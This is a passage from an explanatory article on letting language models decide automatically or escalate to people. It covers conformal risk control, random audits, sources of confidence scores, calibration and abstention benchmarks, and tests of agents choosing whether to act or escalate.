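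The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstained. If the limit is 5% and the system answers a quarter of the questions, up to 20% of its answers may be wrong. An operator who cares about selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, needs a method that limits it directly, such as *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026). Some conformal methods, such as *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025), instead return a set of answers and guarantee that it usually contains a correct one. A person can choose from such a set, but an automated system has to release one decision.

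None of these guarantees covers an individual case. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the highest possible score, and the method releases the answer. The average can also hide a group that does much worse. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on multiple-choice questions. After the mix of question groups changed, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups eliminated the violations for two of the three models on one benchmark, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

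### A test on financial questions

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, apply multiple testing to a workflow in which one model, the generator, writes answers and another, the verifier, checks them. The verifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, along with feedback that the generator can use to revise it. A release rule sets a score threshold and a maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches the threshold within that limit and escalates the task if none does. Cho and Sun considered three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and limits of one to ten rounds, which makes 30 candidate rules.

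The method randomly assigns each pilot task one of the three thresholds and runs the workflow until an answer reaches that threshold. An expert then marks the answer right or wrong. The method can use one label to evaluate several rules, because if an answer passes in round three, every rule with the same threshold and a limit of at least three rounds would have released it. Tasks on which no answer passes don't need expert review, but the method still counts them when estimating the share of tasks each rule would automate.

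The method then calculates a p-value for each rule from the labelled answers that the rule would have released. To correct for the number of rules, it uses a version of Holm's procedure, which tests the rules from strongest evidence to weakest and loosens the threshold each time it approves one. The method then selects the approved rule that automates the most tasks. If it approves none, people handle every task.

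Cho and Sun tested this on 8,495 questions from MultiHiertt, a benchmark about financial reports that contain text and complicated tables. The generator was GPT-5.4 mini and the verifier was GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model. In the calibration questions, revision raised accuracy from 53.6% in the first round to 88.7% in the tenth, so releasing every answer would have broken the 5% limit they set. They required 90% confidence and repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of labels, testing the chosen rules on 1,000 questions they had set aside:

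| Expert labels | Average share of tasks automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 4,000 | 21.67% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The averages improve gradually, but most individual runs either escalated every question or chose the same rule, which allows ten rounds and requires a perfect score. With 1,000 labels, 27 of the 30 runs escalated everything and the other three chose this rule. With 5,000 labels, 29 runs chose it. The rule automates 250 of the test questions (25%) and gets three of them wrong. The error rate barely changes down the table because most of the released answers come from the same rule on the same questions.

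The method needed so many labels partly because few of them were for the threshold it eventually selected, a perfect score of 1.00. Far more answers reach a score of 0.90 or 0.95 than a perfect score, so the experts spent most of their time on labels for the looser thresholds. The published pass rates imply that at most about one label in eight was for the 1.00 threshold. An operator who had chosen to test only that threshold from the start could have approved it with far fewer labels.

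Cho and Sun compared their method with simple rules that use no labels and release an answer after three or five consecutive high scores. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, these rules automated 76.9% to 86.9% of tasks, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. With a threshold of 1.00, they made no errors but automated at most 1.30% of tasks. This comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it should, because a simple rule that released any answer with a single perfect score would have matched its best result. But labels were needed to provide evidence that this rule was safe.

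The number of labels needed to approve a rule depends on its margin, the gap between its true error rate and the limit. Cho and Sun prove that this number grows with the inverse square of the margin, and that no method can improve on this rate of growth. In their simulations, cutting the margin from five percentage points to one raised the labels needed from 600 to 16,300. On a subset of 1,676 harder questions, the perfect-score rule had a measured error rate of 1.48%, yet 800 labels were never enough to approve it at a 5% limit. At a 10% limit, 22 of 30 runs approved it.

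In this study, Cho and Sun produced the method's "expert" labels without financial experts. They used the benchmark's answers, corrected the grading with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and examined ambiguous cases themselves. They also dropped 377 questions whose correct answers they could not establish. A company would still have to deal with such questions, and its experts might disagree about them.

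### What breaks the guarantee after launch

Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes that the generator, the verifier and the mix of tasks stay the same. If a supplier updates either model, the old labels come from a system that is no longer in use. A smaller change can also break the guarantee. After Salem and colleagues changed the prompt, they had to recalibrate the thresholds to restore it.

Changes in the cases cause similar problems. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports tests on medical exam questions arranged so that their difficulty changed over time. A threshold chosen with Learn then Test exceeded a 20% error limit in all ten runs. The paper's own method, which is designed to keep errors within the limit at every point in the sequence, never exceeded it. These sequences were deliberately difficult, and real changes may be milder.

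An operator may not notice any of this, because nobody checks the automated cases. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. In selective automation, people answer only the escalated cases, where the AI had low confidence, so their answers reveal little about the errors it makes with high confidence.

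### Random audits and their cost

The remedy is to send a random sample of the automated cases to people as well. The sample must be random because a reviewer who picks suspicious-looking cases will miss the errors that look fine.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses such audits to adjust the threshold continuously. People review every case below the threshold and a small random share of those above it. If they review 3% of the cases above it, each error they find there counts as about 33, because about 32 others probably went unseen. An error found above the threshold raises the threshold sharply, and one found below lowers it slightly. This keeps the share of the AI's errors that escape review close to a chosen level, even if the cases change or the confidence scores are poor.

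The guarantee takes time to become useful when the target is strict. Suppose an AI has a base error rate of 10%, receives 20,000 cases a month and automates half of them. To meet a selective risk target of 0.1%, only 0.5% of its errors may escape review. With 3% spot checks, the guarantee's margin of uncertainty stays above 0.5 percentage points until the AI has made about 6,700 errors, which takes more than three months.

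In the same operation, suppose a person needs five minutes per case, so automating 10,000 cases a month saves 833 hours. Auditing 3% of them, or 300 cases, takes 25 hours. If a month's audit finds no errors, it shows that the error rate is below 1%, and ten such months show an average below 0.1%. To show 99.9% reliability every month, the operator would have to audit 3,000 cases a month, which takes 250 hours, or 30% of the time saved.

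The smaller audit would still catch a large deterioration fairly quickly. If an update raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, 300 audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in the first month, though about 100 errors would have occurred by then. But even at the old rate of 0.1%, the audits would find an error in about one month in four, so an operator who suspended the system after every error found would often do so needlessly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops tests that limit the chance of a false alarm even when the operator checks the results continuously.

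The number of audits needed depends mainly on how much reliability must be shown, and hardly on the volume of work. An organisation that automates 100,000 cases a month can show 99.9% reliability every month by auditing 3% of them, while one that automates 1,000 would have to check every case for three months to show it once. These figures also assume, as Gibbs and colleagues do, that the auditor is always right. If auditors miss half of the AI's errors, an audit of 3,000 cases that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is below 0.2%.

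## Benchmark tests of whether a language model's confidence tracks its correctness

A statistical test can show that a threshold is unsafe, but it cannot improve a confidence score that ranks wrong answers above right ones. An operator can get a confidence score for a language model's answers in several ways, each of which misses some kinds of error.

### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, an operator can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. For a written answer, a common score is the average log-probability of its tokens. These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But they measure how predictable the wording is, so a right answer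 that the model could phrase in many ways may score badly.

Written reasoning further distorts token probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to compare these probabilities with correctness in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but found that the comparison is unreliable when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the token C is very likely to come next, whether or not C is right. Some suppliers also don't release usable probabilities.

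The operator can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any model. Michael and colleagues could compare the two methods on three models, and stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, or slightly better. But stated percentages are coarse, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. In one of their tests, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

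A third signal is agreement among repeated answers, as in the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how spread out they are across the groups. It is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that split six, three and one give 0.90, and ten answers with the same meaning give zero, even if they are all worded differently. The method requires several runs per case and still misses an error that the model repeats every time.

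A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. The operator trains it on questions for which the model's answers have been marked, using the numbers recorded inside the network as it processes each question. Kadavath and colleagues described such a probe in an early study in 2022. They also found that larger models were better calibrated on factual questions, though later tests don't show steady improvement with size. A probe requires marked examples and access to the model's internals, and companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack that access.

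Finally, a separate model, the verifier, can score the answer, as in Cho and Sun's workflow. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models acting as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A verifier trained on much the same text as the first model may also share its mistakes.

### Errors that a model repeats

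Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how much damage repeated errors do. They tested four small open models on general trivia and two sets of biomedical questions, and compared semantic entropy with a probe. These are the AUROC values on the trivia questions:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
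| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither signal is always better. With Qwen, a large share of the questions had an entropy of almost exactly zero, and no entropy threshold can separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones. The probe's scores for those questions varied, and it often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

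A model with an AUROC of 0.888 may still have to escalate most questions to meet a strict error target. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the model is wrong on 30% of all questions. Escalating 90% of the errors would then leave a coverage of about 50% and a selective risk of 6%. Escalating 99% of them would cut coverage to 19%, and 1.6% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Real scores do worse than this under strict targets when many answers tie for the highest score.

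When Phillips and colleagues ranked Ministral's answers on one of the biomedical sets by an entropy-based score, they could not get the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage. A threshold that met a stricter error target on the calibration questions clearly missed it on new ones. Combining the entropy score with the probe lowered the minimum error rate, and the combination beat entropy alone in most of their tests. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the hardest set, where adding the probe did not reliably help meet a chosen target.

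All four models were small, and larger ones might repeat fewer of their errors. An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives some evidence on this, although they ran it for another purpose. They put SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system released the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply these results:

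| Model | Coverage, without and with the check | Selective risk, without and with the check | Share of errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99%, 70% | 28%, 13% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 93%, 56% | 47%, 25% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 96%, 51% | 49%, 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67%, 54% | 45%, 37% | 67% |

For three of the models, about a third of the errors passed the check, because the model either made the same mistake twice or accepted two different answers as consistent. Opus 4.5 had already declined to answer a third of the questions without being told to, and its remaining errors were harder to catch this way. Comparing more than two answers per question would probably catch more errors, but not those the model makes every time. SimpleQA is also a hard test of memory, and the models had no documents to consult.

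### Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Averaged over all sets, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

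That nine-point gap combines two opposite errors. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got only 59% of questions right, and almost all of them were underconfident on the science and reading questions, where they did very well. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard–easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does. When questions get harder, accuracy falls further than confidence, which produces overconfidence. When they get easier, accuracy rises further than confidence, which produces underconfidence.

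The sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model estimates the age at death and gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American life tables give the actual probability, so scoring doesn't require knowing when any particular person died. The models' average confidence was too high on the one-year questions (34.2%, compared with an actual probability of 9.6%) and too low on the 20-year questions (80.5%, compared with 92.0%).

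Most of the overconfidence came from the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was the most overconfident. Its average confidence was 80%, against a true probability of 53%, and its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence against a true 54.2%. The correlation between confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

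The hard–easy effect is less serious for selective automation than it looks, provided that the operator calibrates on the kind of cases the system will handle. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, but they were still much less confident on the hardest, so their confidence still separated hard questions from easy ones. A threshold set on one kind of work can be unsafe on another. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 95% of the time on routine invoices, answers given with the same confidence may be right far less often on disputed ones.

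The study may also leave out some of the behaviour that matters most to an operator, because Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged instead of choosing an answer. They also kept only the questions on which every model gave a usable response. These exclusions reduced the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

Models may have memorised the answers to many test questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) avoids this problem with KalshiBench, which takes its questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events. Nel gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions about sport, politics, companies and other topics, all settled after the models' training data ended. The models answered 64% to 69% correctly, with an average confidence of 74% to 82%.

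Nel found that GPT-5.2, set to reason at great length, had by far the worst calibration, with an average error of 39.5 percentage points. This is probably an artefact, because the prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes" and GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Its published scores imply that it answered "no" to about 230 of the 300 questions, yet it gave a figure below 50% only once. If its figures do refer to the chosen answer, it was overconfident by about 15 points. That is still more than Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 points, but the difference is weak support for Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning harms calibration.

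Nel also counted errors by how confident each model was in its answer, and those counts avoid the problem. They show what a threshold would have done:

| Model | Error rate on all questions | Above 70% confidence | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.7% | 27.1% | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.7% | 24.7% | 23.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 30.3% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
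| Kimi-K2 | 32.9% | 25.9% | 29.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.3% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 32.4% |

A 90% confidence threshold more than halved DeepSeek's error rate but barely changed Qwen's. Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% increased Kimi's error rate. Some of these figures are based on fewer than 60 questions, so the differences between models may be due to chance. Forecasting is also an unusually hard test, since nobody can know the result of next week's match. But a good forecaster would give lower percentages on such questions, and none of the five models did so reliably.

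### Predicting success before starting the work

All of these scores come with or after the answer. An operator would save more if the model could predict failure before starting, because a long task could then go straight to a person. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, using programming tasks where automatic tests decide whether the work succeeded.

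In one experiment, models from three families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was an exception, with each successive model less overconfident and better at making this distinction.

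In the second experiment, a model was offered nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model saw the results of its earlier contracts before each decision.

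GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly every contract and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more cautious, and was hardly better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' choices were broadly rational given their stated chances of success, so the losses came from errors in those estimates. An operator could get much of the same benefit by raising the confidence threshold for accepting tasks, but neither a higher threshold nor a more cautious model improves the ranking of tasks by likelihood of success.

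In the third experiment, ten models worked on 500 real software problems that need many steps and estimated their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four models, all from OpenAI, ranked their successes above their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. The reasoning models were no better at this than the others, although they did well on LifeEval. On LifeEval a model can calculate the probability from a life table, but to judge its own half-finished program it has to find the mistake in it.

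Barkan and colleagues had to switch off extended reasoning in the first two experiments, which used short tasks, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving the estimate. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do with time to reason.

### When the model decides whether to answer

An operator can tell a model to answer only if it is confident, instead of applying a threshold to a score. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how well this works. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, each with one short, exact answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The model has no search tool or documents, and is told that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Another model marks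 each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets zero. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

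The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined. A rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the answers are wrong. An operator wants to know the selective risk instead. If a is the accuracy on all questions and h is the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up h × (1 − a) of all questions, so:

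**Selective risk = h(1 − a)/(a + h(1 − a)).**

With an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%, wrong answers make up 22.4% of all questions, and the selective risk is 22.4/90.4, or about a quarter. With the same hallucination rate and an accuracy of only 20%, nearly three-quarters of the answers would be wrong. (The formula leaves out partly correct answers.)

The current version has dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 11%. The other figures in this table follow from those numbers:

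| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 63% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much better at declining questions it would get wrong. In every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answers about 27 more than Carbon, getting roughly nine more right and 17 more wrong. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. An operator who needs a selective risk of 1% would need a further check with either model on these questions.

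*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the original questions. About 43% of its answers were wrong. Google's lowest share of wrong answers has since fallen to 7% in about a year, even though the test has become harder.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It isn't among the top three on the main score, which implies that it gets at most about 48% of the questions right. A model can therefore have a very low hallucination rate and a coverage of half or less, and an operator can't determine either coverage or selective risk from the hallucination rate alone.

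The questions test recall without sources, while most office work comes with the relevant documents. A model's error rate on a company's own cases could be far lower, or higher if the documents are confusing. Each result is also a single point on a risk–coverage curve, determined by which questions the model declined to answer. The scores don't show how much its error rate would fall if it declined more of them.

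### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute models' guessing partly to how models learn from text and partly to how developers test them.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will produce errors at least about twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spellings, but the birthday of someone who isn't famous follows no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives, even if the text contains no errors.

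Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to pick ones that guess.

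Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini gave no answer to 2.6% of the questions, and was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2%, and was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the instructions said that only right answers counted and told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%. (More than half of the answers that GPT-5-mini chose to give in the first test were wrong, so abstaining often is no proof of abstaining well.)

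The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the question itself, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right gains by answering if p − (1 − p) × L is above zero, which rearranges to:

**Answer if p > L/(1 + L).**

A penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. This scoring applies Chow's rule to an exam. AA-Omniscience in effect sets a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

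Kalai and colleagues tried this on the same four models as in the two-answer check. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score, because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones. A developer who went by accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalty stated in the question, it raised every model's score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the models picked the better of their two answers instead.)

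The models also abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than 10% of the answers were wrong, although answering at that penalty was worthwhile only above 90% confidence. At a penalty of 3, more than a quarter were wrong. Operators therefore cannot rely on a model to apply the right confidence threshold when they tell it the penalty for an error.

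The argument about incentives is convincing as far as it goes, because the arithmetic of guessing is hard to dispute. The experiment shows that the choice of scoring can determine whether a useful safeguard appears to help or hurt, but not that developers would produce better models if benchmarks changed. The rise in AA-Omniscience scores since 2025 is consistent with that possibility, though the models have also improved in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. This matters less in selective automation, because the operator has to decide how serious an error would be anyway.

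### Training a model to rank its own answers

Developers could also train a model directly to have confidence that tracks its correctness, if the way they score a model shapes its behaviour. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method targets the area under the risk–coverage curve, whereas earlier methods targeted accuracy or calibration.

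In each training step, the model answers a batch of questions several times and states its confidence in each answer. The method sorts all 1,536 answers in the batch by confidence and gives each a weight that grows with its rank. The model receives that weight as a reward if the answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. In a batch of four answers, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08 from least to most confident, so the penalty for a mistake would be about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident. The total reward rises when right answers rank higher and wrong ones lower, whatever percentages the model attaches to them.

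Luo and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of training. One rewards only correct answers, and the other also rewards calibrated confidence. These are the results for Qwen on questions that require combining several facts, of the same kind as in the training:

| Training | Area under the risk–coverage curve | Average calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
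|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The model trained for calibration had by far the smallest calibration error, but the one trained for ranking made better use of its confidence because its confidence differed more between right and wrong answers. On questions that all three trained models got right, or all got wrong, the model trained for correctness alone stated 100% confidence on average when it was right and 98% when it was wrong. The averages were 45% and 39% for the model trained for calibration, and 89% and 52% for the one trained for ranking.

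The gains were smaller on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, training for ranking lowered the area only from 0.44 to 0.41 and raised accuracy at 10% coverage only from 59.1% to 62.0%. Training for correctness alone left Qwen with a worse area on unfamiliar questions than the untrained model had, whether it was trained on facts or on mathematics. This may help explain why developers have improved models' accuracy more than how well their confidence tracks it.

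Luo and colleagues also simulated a stricter use with medical licensing exam questions. The trained models answered 57% to 59% of the questions correctly, and the target was 75% accuracy on the answers they kept. Luo and colleagues chose a threshold for each model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, 1,273 questions. The model trained only for correctness could not reach the target at any threshold. The model trained for calibration kept its answers to 1.4% of the test questions, and 72.2% of those were correct. The model trained for ranking kept 3.0%, and 78.9% of those were correct, which Luo and colleagues present as meeting the target.

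Those percentages represent 13 right answers out of 18 and 30 out of 38. With so few cases, the better model's true accuracy could plausibly be 65%, and the difference between the two models could easily be chance. Even at face value, the better model achieved a coverage of only 3% at a selective risk of about 21%. Luo and colleagues expect a stronger model to cover more, which is likely, since these two are small and date from 2024. The method also needs questions whose answers a program can check, so it does not yet extend to open-ended work such as writing a report or handling a long conversation with a customer.

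## Tests of language-model agents that choose between acting and escalating

An agent is a model that can use tools to search records, send messages or change files. Unlike a model in a question-answering test, which only gives an answer and its confidence, an agent must also either act on its answer or pass the case to a person. An operator can leave that choice to the agent or have software compare the agent's stated confidence with a threshold. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mostly on tasks that end in a single decision. Longer tasks are harder to automate this way because an agent can do harm before it finishes.

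### Agents that make the choice themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases from large datasets of human behavior. Each model had to predict, for example, whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest kept a booking, or which of two films a viewer rated higher, and explain its prediction in one sentence. The model was then shown its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate the case.

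Most prompts also included a hint about how predictable the case was, such as the fact that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By comparing how often a model escalated when the hints were strong or weak, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half of the time. Chow's rule converts each threshold into the cost of an error that would justify it:

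| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

The thresholds come from straight lines fitted to each model's escalation rates. A value above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%. The lines are rough summaries because several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

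These prompts did not mention costs, so no threshold was right or wrong. But a company that only replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would switch from an agent that escalates unless it is very sure to one that acts when it is only slightly more than 50% sure. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints, so that a model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If it escalated as often as it had with hints of 90% accuracy, they took its estimate to be 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but its errors ranged from an underestimate of 38 percentage points on one type of loan application to an overestimate of 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment.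 The method infers the estimate from behaviour, so anything else that makes a model escalate also affects the result.

A model's estimate of its own accuracy did not predict its escalation threshold either. Mixtral gave the highest estimate, 97%, but still escalated most cases. An operator who lets an agent decide when to escalate therefore has to measure both the estimate and the threshold.

### Telling an agent what errors cost

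An operator could instead state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes the right threshold 75%. They put the hints back and counted how often each model made the right choice, with and without extra reasoning:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
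| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only with both changes. With reasoning alone, its predictions became more accurate but it escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and most with both. Even with both, it chose wrongly about one time in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed. The models tested by Kalai and colleagues had a similar problem when the question stated a penalty for errors.

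Fine-tuning nearly eliminated these mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of an escalation. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases in every test, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the method it had learned, but it made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This worked when an error cost 50 times as much as an escalation, because almost any plausible accuracy then calls for escalation. When an error cost four times as much, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to calculate when to escalate but not to estimate its own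 accuracy, so an operator would still have to get that estimate from another source.

The design also made escalation look better than it might be in practice. The test counted whatever people had decided as the right answer, so an escalated case could not go wrong. The only OpenAI models tested were the two smaller versions of GPT-5, and larger models may follow stated costs more closely.

### Clinical audits with a confidence threshold

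In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, software decides whether to act or escalate by applying a threshold to the agent's stated confidence. Sixteen systems each carried out the same 750 audits. A system could answer yes or no, or conclude that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous. One of the last two verdicts was correct in a fifth of the cases, so they do not count as abstentions.

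Chatrath and colleagues used half of the audits to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. The table shows eight of the systems. Its last column gives the share of test cases people had to review when the target for the AI and the reviewers together was 76%.

| System | Accuracy on all cases | Ranking quality (AUROC) | Accuracy on the half it was surest of | Cases reviewed |
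|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 83.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 83.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 82.8% | 10.9% (failed the test) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 74.5% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 79.8% | 61.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 79.8% | 33.9% |

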